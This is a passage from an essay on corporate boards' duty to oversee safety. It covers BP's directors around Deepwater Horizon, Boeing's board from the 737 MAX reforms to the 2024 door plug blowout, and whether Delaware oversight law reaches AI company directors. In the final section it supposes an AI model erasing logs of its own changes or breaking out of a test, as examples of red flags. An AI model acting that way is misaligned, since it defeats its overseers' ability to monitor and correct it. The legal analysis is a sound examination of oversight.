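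The CSB did not explain why this took until 2016. In 2008 the two sides disagreed about whether an adviser could replace a director, and Bresland also wanted to be sure the request suited the British authorities. The most likely reason for the agreement is that BP could by then point to new directors as well as an adviser.

On 13 April 2016, the CSB released the last two volumes of its investigation of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB* (2016). In one of them, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the agency complained of BP's "resistance" to the recommendation that it closed six weeks later. The complaint and the closure could both be fair, because the complaint concerned the board of 2010 and the closure concerned the board of 2016.

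The CSB had nevertheless lowered its standard from refinery experience to a background "related to" effective oversight, which is much easier to find. A former regulator who had never worked in a refinery might have it. The CSB didn't name the directors it had in mind and concluded only that BP "appears" to have met the recommendation's intent. Closing the recommendation is good evidence that BP had satisfied the agency, but it doesn't establish that a refinery expert ever sat on the board.

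### What investigators said about the board of 2010

The Deepwater Horizon belonged to Transocean, a contractor BP had hired to drill the Macondo well. On the day of the explosion, the crew was preparing to leave the well temporarily sealed, which meant replacing heavy drilling mud, whose weight helps hold back oil and gas, with lighter seawater. A test of whether the well was sealed gave conflicting pressure readings, but the crew went ahead. Oil and gas then rose up the well in a blowout, an uncontrolled release. Besides the 11 deaths, the disaster caused 17 injuries and a massive oil spill.

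President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. It blamed a "culture of complacency" in the companies involved and called for a commitment to safety from the highest levels of management. But Ben Heineman complained in *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball*, published by Harvard Business Review, that its 306-page report contained "barely a word" about the role of BP's board and senior managers. He thought the commission should have asked why their attention to safety after Texas City had not prevented another disaster. By his account, the commission left open whether the directors were at fault. According to the CSB, BP's own investigation did not cover management and organisational causes.

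The CSB is therefore the main source on the directors. It concluded that the boards of both BP and Transocean were "not sufficiently engaged in process safety". It found that on the day of the disaster, none of BP's independent directors had a background in refinery operations and process safety, and none of those on the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling relevant to a well like Macondo. Anderson's record does not contradict this, because a person can run an energy company without having worked in offshore drilling.

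The CSB based much of its criticism of the board on what BP had told shareholders, including in its annual reports, which are a poor guide to what directors ask in private. The CSB was more certain that the board lacked expertise than that expertise would have helped. It said it was "a legitimate question" whether a director who knew drilling and process safety could have improved the board's oversight of Macondo, but did not claim that such a director would have prevented the blowout.

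#### The indicators

The CSB examined an edition of the Orange Book that combined figures from BP's exploration and production business worldwide, so the directors again had totals that could hide a dangerous site. That edition set no targets, and its indicators did not show the condition of the barriers that prevent major accidents.

BP kept a separate set of figures for the Gulf of Mexico, the Maroon Book. Some of its entries for 2009 were:

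| Measure | Type of indicator | Figure for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Lagging | 0 |
| Losses of containment | Lagging | 26 at BP, 2 at contractors |
| Overdue inspections and tests | Leading | No figure |
| Major accident risk assessments completed | Leading | No figure |
| Actions from those assessments completed | Leading | No figure |

The gaps in this document show that adding a leading indicator to a form achieves little if nobody fills it in. They don't prove what the directors saw, because the directors received the Orange Book instead.

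The Maroon Book also had no entry for kicks, which occur when oil or gas starts to enter a well. A kick can become a blowout if the crew does not control it, and several Transocean rigs working for BP had had kicks. A drilling expert would almost certainly have asked how many kicks there had been. A refinery expert might have asked for the same figure in different terms, since she would have wanted to know how often a barrier had nearly failed.

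Senior managers still took comfort from injury rates. In BP's annual report for 2009, Tony Hayward, Browne's successor as chief executive, highlighted a 20 per cent improvement in recordable injuries. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010, the year the rig exploded, had been its best ever for safety by its usual measures, and awarded bonuses on that basis.

### Whether an expert would have made a difference

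BP had gone three years without the director the CSB wanted. That was ample time to fill one seat, so it is more accurate to say that BP chose not to make the appointment than that the expertise came too late. Bowman's expertise plainly did come too late.

Lateness better explains why BP's main reform, a company-wide set of safety rules called the Operating Management System, failed. BP announced it in 2006 in response to Texas City and began introducing it widely in 2008. By the end of 2009, 47 of its 54 exploration and production sites had adopted it, and BP said the Gulf of Mexico had done so. But one interviewee told the CSB that the drilling organisation there "had just started this year", meaning 2010.

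The Macondo team therefore assessed the well's risks with an older method from 2001, which BP had designed to make drilling more efficient. The team rated the risk of losing control of the well as "medium", with a cost of $1 million to $3 million, because it had in mind the loss of the well, not a deadly blowout. For a medium risk, the method required further precautions only if they were worth the money, and the team proposed none. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the CSB had already said in its preliminary findings that BP's offshore assessments "focused on financial risks, not process safety risks".

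The drilling unit was due to adopt the newer approach to risk in June 2010, two months after the explosion. This was more than bad luck, because a draft internal plan had warned in January 2010 that the unit's risk registers often left out major accidents. The team completed the Macondo register later that month, and nobody revised it to deal with the problem.

#### Refineries and rigs

The record better supports the idea that BP had looked for safety expertise in the wrong part of the business. The Baker Panel studied refineries, Wilson monitored them, and the CSB recommended a director who knew them. Even if BP had followed that recommendation exactly, it might still have had nobody on the board who understood deepwater wells. The CSB seems to have recognised this by 2016, when it wrote that the board needed adequate knowledge of both refining and drilling.

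BP's safety planning also left out the rigs it hired. In January 2010 the company identified blowouts as one of the two greatest major accident risks in its Gulf drilling. It had a process for studying such risks and put the Deepwater Horizon in the "high risk" category, but it never carried out the study for that rig or any other contracted rig. The safety plans that came out of the process covered only rigs that BP owned, and it owned only one in the Gulf.

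A director who knew nothing about drilling could have found this gap by asking whether the new safety rules applied to the equipment BP hired as well as the equipment it owned. Refinery experience would have helped her see why that mattered, and so would remembering that everyone killed at Texas City was a contractor. So the refinery expert the CSB wanted might have been useful, though less so than someone who also knew drilling.

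The reforms had not clearly succeeded even where BP did apply them. Hayward reported that major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen by 90 per cent since 2005, but the annual report did not give the number of incidents, and OSHA was still citing Texas City for hundreds of violations. The focus on refineries can't be the whole explanation if they still had serious problems.

The CSB compared BP with Pike River Coal, a New Zealand company whose mine exploded in November 2010. None of its six directors had experience of underground coal mining, although the chairman knew metal mining. This supports the view that expertise has to match the hazard. But even an experienced coal miner would have been of little use on Pike River's safety committee, because it had not met for 13 months. The board also did not know that an insurance survey had identified the risk of a methane explosion.

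#### How far a board can reach

A more pessimistic view is that board expertise has little effect on operations. The crew, who worked for another company, misjudged the pressure test within a few hours. Directors would not normally see the risk register for a single well. Nobody on the board could have corrected either mistake on the day.

But boards influence what managers are paid to achieve. BP's vice-president for drilling at the time of the disaster told the CSB that his performance contract contained cost targets but no process safety goals. Savings had cut the 2009 operating budget by about 10 per cent. The CSB thought directors could not challenge such contracts if they did not understand the implications. After the disaster, Hayward's successor, Bob Dudley, ordered a review of pay throughout BP so that it would reward safety. The company's leaders could have ordered the same review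 in 2007, when the Baker Panel asked the board to tie executives' rewards to process safety.

Heineman suggested comparing BP with ExxonMobil, which introduced a strict safety system in 1992, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and applied it to contractors too. The national commission listed 79 incidents of lost well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, and none involved ExxonMobil. This could mean that a mature management system matters more than who sits on the board, but the count is weak evidence without knowing how many wells each company drilled and how difficult they were. It also includes no information about ExxonMobil's directors.

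BP's experience does not show whether an expert director would have helped, because BP did not have one when the rig exploded. It is evidence against relying on the measures BP had instead. An adviser confined to refineries, a renamed committee and a quarterly report did not get the new safety rules applied to the Deepwater Horizon in time. An expert director who joined alongside Anderson and immediately asked about hired rigs would have had eleven weeks to get an answer and persuade BP to act on it, or three years if BP had appointed her when the CSB first asked.

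## What Boeing changed, and the 2024 door plug failure

By the end of 2021 Boeing's board had a safety committee, and the directors included a retired airline pilot and the former head of a jet-engine maker. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, because factory workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold it. Nobody died. The accident is a better test of expert directors than the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because Boeing had appointed such directors beforehand.

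### The directors' review of 2019

In April 2019, a month after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board set up a Committee on Airplane Policies and Processes, chaired by Edmund Giambastiani, the retired admiral. Muilenburg, the chief executive, had asked for the review, Insurance Journal reported. According to AirInsight, the committee's original task was to "confirm the effectiveness of our policies and processes" for safety on the 737 MAX. This was an odd instruction after two crashes, because it assumed the policies and processes were effective.

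The committee worked for five months and did recommend real changes, which the full board adopted. Boeing (2019) announced them on 25 September. They included:

- All engineers would report to the chief engineer, who would report directly to the chief executive.
- A new Product and Services Safety organisation would investigate employees' anonymous safety concerns and cases of undue pressure. It would report to senior management and to a committee of the board.
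- The Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf would report to this organisation.
- The chief engineer would review every report of a safety problem or a potential one.
- Boeing would work with airlines to re-examine its assumptions about flight decks and the pilots who use them.

Five days later Muilenburg announced that he was acting on the recommendations, in a second statement from Boeing (2019).

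The board had already approved a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August to oversee the safe design, manufacture, operation and maintenance of Boeing's products. This filled the most obvious gap that Zurn later described in her ruling. The committee's first members were Giambastiani, Lawrence Kellner and Lynn Good, the chief executive of the electricity company Duke Energy. Boeing pointed out that all three had led organisations where safety is paramount. But they also became defendants in the shareholders' suit, which accused them of neglecting their duties as directors, and Kellner had chaired the Audit Committee during the crashes.

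The board also added "safety-related experience" to the criteria it would consider when choosing directors, but did not commit to appointing anyone who had it.

The review covered how Boeing designed and developed aircraft, a natural choice after two crashes involving badly designed software. The recommendations included little about how the factories assembled aircraft. Boeing's announcement also contained no assessment of what the directors had done between the crashes.

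### How expertise became a requirement

Boeing, its directors and the two pension funds filed a settlement on 5 November 2021, two months after Zurn let the suit go ahead. She approved it in February 2022. The requirement that Boeing have directors with relevant expertise comes from this agreement, which built on the company's own reforms. No court decided after a trial that the directors had needed such expertise or had broken any duty. Zurn stressed in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) that the directors "have not been held liable", and the court's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022) records that they deny all wrongdoing.

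#### Who paid

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million under the terms in the company's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021). Legal fees of $18.26 million were deducted, so Boeing received about $219 million. The payment was a settlement, and the directors paid none of it themselves. MacLellan incorrectly describes it as a "$246 million fine" paid by the board.

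This was the largest recovery on a Caremark claim in Delaware, but only about 1 per cent of what the crashes had cost Boeing. In 2020 the company put its losses at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation costs. The directors and officers had $550 million of insurance, of which the insurers paid 43 per cent.

A shareholder named Walter Ryan objected that the directors should pay part of the settlement themselves. His lawyer, Clinton Krislov, told the court that Muilenburg had left with $62 million and that even a million from him would have sent a signal. Zurn thought the desire for contrition was understandable but approved the settlement without personal payments. She reasoned that a trial might have led to a finding of liability and more money, but could not have reformed Boeing's board. The funds' lawyers added that the insurers would not have paid if the funds had also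 insisted on personal contributions. The settlement is a reasonable deal for shareholders, but it leaves directors with little financial reason to fear similar suits.

Joel Friedlander, who represented the pension funds, had accused the board of having no safety oversight. But he thought it would have been "very difficult" to prove that the directors' bad faith before the Lion Air crash had let a defective aircraft reach the market, and he doubted he could prove that oversight would have prevented that crash. He considered the claim about the months between the crashes stronger. Friedlander was defending a settlement, so he had good reason to dwell on the risks of a trial.

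#### What Boeing agreed to change

Several of the terms made permanent, or at least longer-lasting, what Boeing had already done:

| Subject | What Boeing agreed to | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' expertise | Add one director, and keep at least three, with a background in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight | Two such directors, by Friedlander's count |
| Safety committee | Independent members only, with relevant expertise as far as possible | The committee itself, since 2019 |
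| Safety reports | The chief aerospace safety officer reports regularly to the committee, and at least twice a year to the full board | A safety organisation meant to report to the committee |
| Chair and chief executive | A by-law keeping the two jobs separate | Two different people, since October 2019 |
| Executives' pay | Keep taking safety measures into account | The same practice |
| Ombudsperson | A neutral person who hears concerns from employees doing the FAA's work | Nothing equivalent |

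Boeing also promised to tell the public what it had done to improve safety since the crashes. The *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022), one example of this reporting, is Boeing's own account of "fundamental changes" to its oversight of safety.

The ombudsperson was to stay for at least five years and the other measures for at least four. If the four years ran from the final judgment, they ended in March 2026. After that, the board could drop the rule on three directors, because the rule is in Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles*, which the board can amend on its own. When the board amended Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) in December 2025, it kept the wording on members' expertise.

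The rule is quite loose. A director qualifies by knowing about or having worked in any one of three fields: aerospace (including aviation), engineering, or the oversight of product safety. On an ordinary reading, the 2018 board would probably have met the requirement, with Muilenburg, Kellner and Giambastiani as its three qualified directors. Friedlander seems to have read the rule more strictly, since he counted only two qualified directors when Kellner, a former airline chief, was still chairman. But a committee of Boeing's own board decides who qualifies.

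#### Reports or knowledge

The most direct argument in either case about whether directors themselves need technical knowledge took place at the approval hearing. Ryan wanted Boeing to appoint a pilot certified to fly its newest aircraft. Zurn asked Krislov why better reports from engineers and pilots would not achieve the same thing. She pointed out that the legal duty to set up a reporting system does not require directors to have technical expertise.

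In his reply, Krislov no longer insisted that a pilot sit on the board, as long as someone who had flown the aircraft or its simulator reported to it regularly. He worried about accounts from people "three levels upward" who pass on what they have heard. Regular firsthand reports would have cost Boeing very little and would have addressed the problem of secondhand information, which neither an expert director nor a longer report solves alone.

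Friedlander thought Ryan's proposal added nothing to the settlement, but he defended the value of expertise itself. Even if directors get the reports, he asked, "do they really understand the significance of them?" A board might not need every member to be a safety expert, but it could be lacking if it had none.

Zurn described the law correctly, but Friedlander's point is better advice on how to run a board, because BP's safety committee received reports every year and accepted misleading totals.

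The ombudsperson partly addressed Krislov's worry about second-hand accounts. Under the terms reproduced in Ombuds Blog (2021), the ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer but meets the board's safety committee in private at least once a year, and can go to it at any time if management is not dealing with a problem. Friedlander told the court that concerns from line employees, "whether they be pilots or mechanics", would reach the committee. But under the terms, only employees who do delegated work for the FAA can use the ombudsperson. A mechanic on the assembly line would have to use Boeing's general reporting system, though Boeing also had to send the committee information about those reports.

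In 2022, Boeing's directors settled another suit, which the Seafarers Pension Plan had filed in Chicago in 2019 under the federal rules on what companies tell shareholders before a vote. A judge sent the dispute to Delaware, but an appeals court revived it, according to an article reproduced by Cohen Milstein (2022). Insurers paid $6.25 million and Boeing changed a by-law on where shareholders may sue, under the terms in Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative and Class Actions*. Much of the dispute was about which court should hear the case, so it adds little evidence about how the board oversaw safety.

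### The new directors

In its 2026 proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before they vote, Boeing counted ten new independent directors since 2019. These directors, together with the new chief executive, had the most relevant experience:

| Joined | Director | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Stayce Harris | Retired Air Force lieutenant general and United Airlines pilot, with more than 10,000 hours flying Boeing aircraft |
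| 2021 | David Joyce | Head of GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, from 2009 to 2020 |
| 2024 | Kelly Ortberg | Boeing's chief executive, with experience in aerospace technology |
| 2025 | Brad Tilden | Former chief executive of Alaska Air Group, with expertise in managing airline safety |

*Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety* (Shepardson and Johnson, 2021) mentions Harris and Joyce as recent additions, so both were on the board more than two years before the door plug failed. Joyce probably came closest to the expertise the CSB had wanted at BP, because he had run a company that built jet engines, which can fail catastrophically if a factory makes a small mistake. Harris knew what it was like to fly Boeing's aircraft, though Krislov doubted that she had ever flown a 737.

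Boeing also kept appointing financial experts to its board. Lynne Doughtie, a former head of the accountancy firm KPMG in the United States, joined in January 2021. Ten months after the door plug failure, Boeing (2024) announced that Tim Buckley would join the board and bring "the voice of the investor". He had led Vanguard, the fund manager that voted against Kellner in 2020. A company with Boeing's debts and losses needs directors who understand finance, so his appointment doesn't prove that the board had lost interest in safety.

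Quartr's *The Boeing Company (BA) Proxy Filing summary* lists twelve candidates for election in 2026. Only two of them, Good and Robert Bradway, were among the fifteen people named as defendants in the 737 MAX suit.

#### Praise and criticism in January 2024

Eleven days after the door plug failure, MacLellan published two opposing views of Boeing's board. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, praised Boeing for replacing directors from finance, government and trade with experts in aviation and risk, and said she would have chosen much the same board. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, called the board a "serial offender" that had not learned from its mistakes.

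Pozner and Minow could both be right, because Pozner was judging who sat on the board and Minow what it had done. The critics also had a strong point about the people who had stayed. When the door plug blew out, David Calhoun, the lead director between the two crashes, was chief executive, and Kellner was chairman. In 2019, Jon Ostrower, the editor of an aviation publication, had asked whether promoting these two would fix anything, because both had "consistently blessed" Boeing's strategy. Glass Lewis again advised shareholders to vote against Kellner in 2021. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, whose grandniece died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, had wanted the entire board to resign.

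Companies usually keep a few experienced directors through a crisis to preserve knowledge of how the company works. At Boeing, this meant that new experts served under two men who had been on the board when it failed to discuss whether the 737 MAX was safe. A new director can ask such a chairman hard questions, but the chairman sets the agenda and has less reason than most to re-examine what the board did.

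### How four missing bolts got past the inspectors

Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. Six minutes after take-off, a door plug, a panel that fills an unneeded emergency exit opening, came off the left side of the aircraft. The cabin lost pressure at nearly 15,000 feet, and escaping air pulled objects out through the hole. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

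The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 17 months and found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair, taken out its four bolts and closed it again without putting them back. Investigators said that any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The investigators never found the bolts or learned who had closed the plug.

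Boeing had two safeguards against this. Its procedures allowed only certain trained technicians to open or close a plug, but none of them was at work when somebody closed this one, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. An inspector should also have checked the finished job, but no inspection took place because nobody had properly recorded the work. Like MCAS, which had depended on a single sensor, the inspection could fail because of one error.

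The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide "adequate training, guidance, and oversight" to its factory workers. "Oversight" here means supervision on the assembly line, which is managers' work, so the finding does not by itself count against the directors. Two other findings bear more directly on the board. Airport Industry-News reported that the FAA had known about repeated problems with Boeing's record-keeping and had not dealt with them effectively. CBS News quoted Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, as saying that the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA. If the regulator had seen the problem more than once, people at Boeing had seen it too, and the warning could in principle have reached the board.

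Hindsight is a smaller problem here than it was with the 737 MAX. Unrecorded work is dangerous in any aircraft factory, and the FAA had identified poor record-keeping at Boeing before the accident, although nobody could have predicted that this plug on this aircraft would lose its bolts.

### What the FAA's expert panel found

On 26 February 2024, seven weeks after the accident, a panel of outside experts reported on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the study in 2020 because of the 737 MAX crashes. The members came from the FAA, airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* reports that they conducted more than 250 interviews, read more than 4,000 pages of documents, and had not been asked to explain any particular accident. Their report therefore shows fairly well what Boeing's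 reforms had achieved in general.

Some of the findings closely match things the board had asked for more than four years earlier:

| What the directors recommended in 2019 | What the panel found in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Investigate anonymous concerns and undue pressure | Employees who check aircraft doubted that they could raise issues without retaliation |
| Make people throughout the company more aware of safety issues | "A lack of awareness of safety-related metrics at all levels of the organization" |
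| Re-examine assumptions about flight decks and pilots | Too little attention to human factors, and too little input from pilots |

Human factors is the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it. According to FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*, Boeing had cut the number of engineers working on it in the years before 2018 and was reportedly rebuilding the team by the time the panel reported. The recommendation therefore had some effect, but Boeing had promised to think harder about pilots in September 2019, and outsiders still found the effort inadequate in 2024.

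The retaliation finding that Koenig (2024) reported is more worrying for the settlement. Boeing had to have its ombudsperson in place by August 2022, nine months after the court's scheduling order. Eighteen months after that deadline, some employees still did not trust the company to protect them. The ombudsperson's direct access to the board is of little use to employees who are afraid to raise concerns with the ombudsperson.

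The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees over safety culture. If managers believed the culture was healthy, they would have told the directors so in good faith, and a safety committee that relied on their reports would have heard the more favorable account even if its members had technical expertise.

Boeing had by then introduced a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. The panel found that people throughout the company did not thoroughly understand it. In a statement about the report, the Senate Commerce Committee called for systems that are effective "not in name – but in reality". The Baker Panel had likewise checked whether BP's refineries had only "paper systems".

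The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. The FAA accepted all 53 in September 2024 and committed to tracking each one until it was complete, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### What the directors learned and what they did

The directors received more information about safety than their predecessors had, and the regular reports they received satisfied Zurn, who dismissed the later suit in 2026. The reports are less reassuring to passengers, because factory workers can evidently skip the paperwork on a job that could bring down an aircraft even when the board hears about safety at every meeting.

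It is harder to tell whether the reports contained the right information. Under the settlement, the safety committee had to hear about employees' complaints, the FAA's airworthiness directives (orders to correct unsafe conditions) and significant communications with the FAA. If the FAA's complaints about record-keeping counted as significant, the committee should have known about them, and the directors did too little to make sure that Boeing acted on the warning. If managers thought the complaints routine, they might not have passed them on to the committee. The directors would then have had the same trouble as BP's committee, which learned only what managers thought worth passing on. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

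A director who understood aircraft manufacturing could have asked for a figure that was not on the settlement's list, namely how often workers remove parts without recording it. Boeing could not have found the answer in its records, since the problem was that the records did not exist. Somebody would have had to go to the factory and compare finished aircraft with their paperwork. This needn't be a huge exercise. Suppose that workers fail to record two in every hundred panels they reopen. Inspectors who checked 100 reopened panels at random would have this chance of finding at least one:

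1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

Joyce had led a manufacturer, so he would have been well placed to ask for such a check. Boeing does not publish what its directors say in meetings, so there is no public record of whether he or anyone else did. If they did ask, it did not keep this aircraft from leaving the factory without its bolts.

#### Was it too soon to expect results?

Pozner thought that culture is "sticky", that changes made by a board take time to reach a company's operations, and that the newest directors were probably only just becoming effective. This explanation has some merit, because Boeing is an enormous company and Harris and Joyce had each been directors for less than three years. But the safety committee and the new reporting lines dated from 2019, which seems long enough to get mechanics to record which bolts they remove. If change does take that long, the case for appointing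 experts after an accident is also weaker, because the company could easily have another accident before they had much effect.

Another explanation is that the reforms concentrated on the wrong hazard. The 2019 review dealt mostly with design, and the settlement gave an ombudsperson to the engineers who certify aircraft, but the door plug failed because of work on the assembly line. This explains the review's shortcomings better than the board's, because the safety committee's remit had covered manufacturing and production from the beginning, and at least one director knew a good deal about both.

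Ortberg replaced Calhoun as chief executive in the summer of 2024, and by November Steve Mollenkopf had replaced Kellner as board chair. Neither new leader had been a defendant in the 737 MAX suit. In June 2025 Homendy said that Ortberg had made many safety improvements but that Boeing needed to do more, as OPB (2025) reported. Choosing a chief executive is the most powerful thing a board can do for safety, so the directors deserve some of the credit, though they made the change only after the accident.

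The NTSB asked Boeing to redesign the plug, fit the new design to aircraft already in service, train workers, and track the parts they remove, according to FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. The redesign matters most because it does not depend on anyone's memory or paperwork. By March 2026 Boeing was reporting record deliveries and stable production to investors. Directors in 2018 had also heard mostly about production, and faster production puts more pressure on the workers who are supposed to stop and record what they remove. The new committee could learn more by asking how many of the FAA panel's 44 recommendations Boeing had completed, and who outside the company had checked, than from another year without an accident.

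## Whether AI company directors owe the same duty

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so their directors owe the duty of oversight that shareholders accused Boeing's board of neglecting. No Delaware court has decided whether this duty requires them to monitor catastrophic risks from AI, such as someone using a model to carry out a mass attack or the company losing control of the model.

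### Who may sue, and for whom the directors act

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form Delaware created in 2013. Section 365 of the state's corporation law, as printed in Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024), requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. OpenAI's charter goes further by requiring the board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on matters of safety and security.

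None of this lets the public sue the directors for neglecting humanity. Under the same section, in Justia's *2018 Delaware Code* (2018), a person's interest in the public benefit does not create a duty to that person. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is a smaller stake, under section 367 in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023).

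That alternative matters a great deal for Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* At that valuation, 2 per cent of the company is worth $30 billion, but once the shares trade, a $2 million holding, or one 750,000th of the company, would be enough.

An oversight claim like the one against Boeing's board rests on the duty of loyalty, not the balancing duty, so a shareholder could probably bring one with a much smaller stake than a balancing claim requires. A company might argue that a complaint about neglecting the public is really a balancing claim, and courts have issued too few rulings on PBCs to settle the point. Any money recovered would go to the company, not to people injured by a model.

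PBC status may help such a suit slightly, because a company that promises in its charter to develop AI responsibly can hardly treat safety as a side issue. But Anthropic has told investors that its directors are protected from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that take all three interests into account. Still, a board that never asked about a danger would struggle to show that its decision to accept it was informed.

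Other developers have different legal forms. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta began as ordinary Delaware corporations, without a PBC's balancing duty. SpaceX, which has an AI division, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so a suit against its directors would depend on Texas law.

### The argument for a duty

The argument for a duty has two premises:

1. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control are mission-critical risks for a company that develops the most powerful AI models.
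2. The board of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to monitor its mission-critical risks.

If both are true, the directors must arrange to hear regularly about these dangers and must not knowingly ignore a serious warning.

The second premise is more secure because it comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream. In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, in a case about sexual misconduct at McDonald's. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas and report red flags to the board. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies this duty to AI companies. A chief technology officer who learned that a model had begun erasing the logs of its own changes would have to tell the directors.

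The first premise is easiest to defend for Anthropic and OpenAI. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and these two companies mostly sell access to AI models. If customers or governments stopped trusting the models, the companies would have little else to sell. Their leaders have also publicly warned about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI development had a 25 per cent chance of leading to disastrous outcomes. An Anthropic director could not easily claim to be unaware of that possibility.

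Alphabet also has its search and advertising businesses. *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that a diversified company can be more exposed if it relies on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code or training and so becomes better at making further changes. A fault in that system could spread to every product built with it. That is a good reason for concern if a company runs all its products this way, but someone would have to prove that it does. The argument fits Anthropic better if the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has read the company's share-sale filing correctly. On that reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

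There are still reasons to doubt the first premise. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, points out that Delaware judges have not clearly defined what counts as mission-critical. *The Ungovernable Machine* accepts that the courts have not automatically applied the idea to software, and that the Blue Bell case involved an immediate physical danger and established regulation. A catastrophe for the world is also not necessarily one for the company. If a customer used a model to help make a weapon and no law held the developer responsible, the developer might lose little money. I expect the public reaction would be ruinous, but a shareholder would have to plead facts showing harm to the company.

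Even if both premises hold, the duty is modest. *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), by Fenwick lawyers Bafus, Bell and Grasso, discusses boards that use AI to monitor their own companies and concludes that the Caremark test does not require directors to understand the algorithm in depth. The same is probably true of directors who oversee a company that builds AI. It would also be hard to accuse a board of having no oversight system if it had a working safety committee, such as the one Anthropic has set up. A committee that exists mainly on paper is a weaker defence. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the Court of Chancery let a claim go ahead against directors of a vehicle-parts maker whose audit committee had failed to follow up years of warnings from auditors.

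### Legal duties and business risks

The main objection is that oversight claims have mostly succeeded where directors neglected the company's legal duties. Delaware judges have been unwilling to hold directors liable for failing to monitor business risk alone. The best-known cases follow this pattern closely:

| Case | What the directors allegedly neglected | Legal duties involved | Did the claim survive? |
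|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup (2009) | Exposure to risky mortgages | None | No |
| Blue Bell (2019) | Listeria in ice cream | Food safety rules | Yes |
| Clovis (2019) | Trials of a drug company's main product | Rules on drug trials | Yes |
| *Hughes v. Hu* (2020) | Irregular dealings and weak accounts | Financial reporting rules | Yes |
| AmerisourceBergen (2020) | Illegal repackaging of cancer drugs | Drug safety law | Yes |
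| Boeing (2021) | Aircraft safety | Aviation safety rules | Yes |
| Marriott (2021) | Security of guests' data | No breach that directors knew of | No |
| SolarWinds (2022) | Cybersecurity | No breach by the company | No |

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit. Its shareholders said the directors had ignored plain warnings, including economists' worries about house prices and the failure of other lenders. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. He treated the warnings as signs of a worsening market, not of wrongdoing at Citigroup, and wrote that the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or misjudging business risk. He said this applied even to expert directors, so financial experts on a bank's risk committee were not liable merely because of their expertise.

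Public predictions that AI might kill everyone look similar to the warnings in the Citigroup case. They are alarming but general, and experts disagree about them. A report to the board that one of the company's own models had broken out of a test would be much closer to the Lion Air crash.

Showing that AI safety is mission-critical would not be enough to win a case against an AI company's directors, as the SolarWinds suit illustrates. Hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' software and used it to get into the networks of its customers, including several federal agencies. Shareholders alleged that the committees responsible for cybersecurity had told the full board nothing about it for more than two years. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a company of this kind,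 but he dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke the law or that its directors acted in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision.

Glasscock also stressed that outside criminals had caused the harm. Misuse of an AI model resembles SolarWinds because a criminal directly causes the harm in both. Loss of control is closer to Blue Bell or Boeing, where the company's own product caused the harm.

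Bafus and colleagues think oversight of AI may follow the same path as oversight of cybersecurity, and quote the Marriott ruling's statement that corporate governance "must evolve" as the law and risks of cybersecurity develop. But Marriott's directors won, and ABTL's *On Securities Litigation* contrasts the case with Boeing's because the Marriott board's own records helped to defeat the claim.

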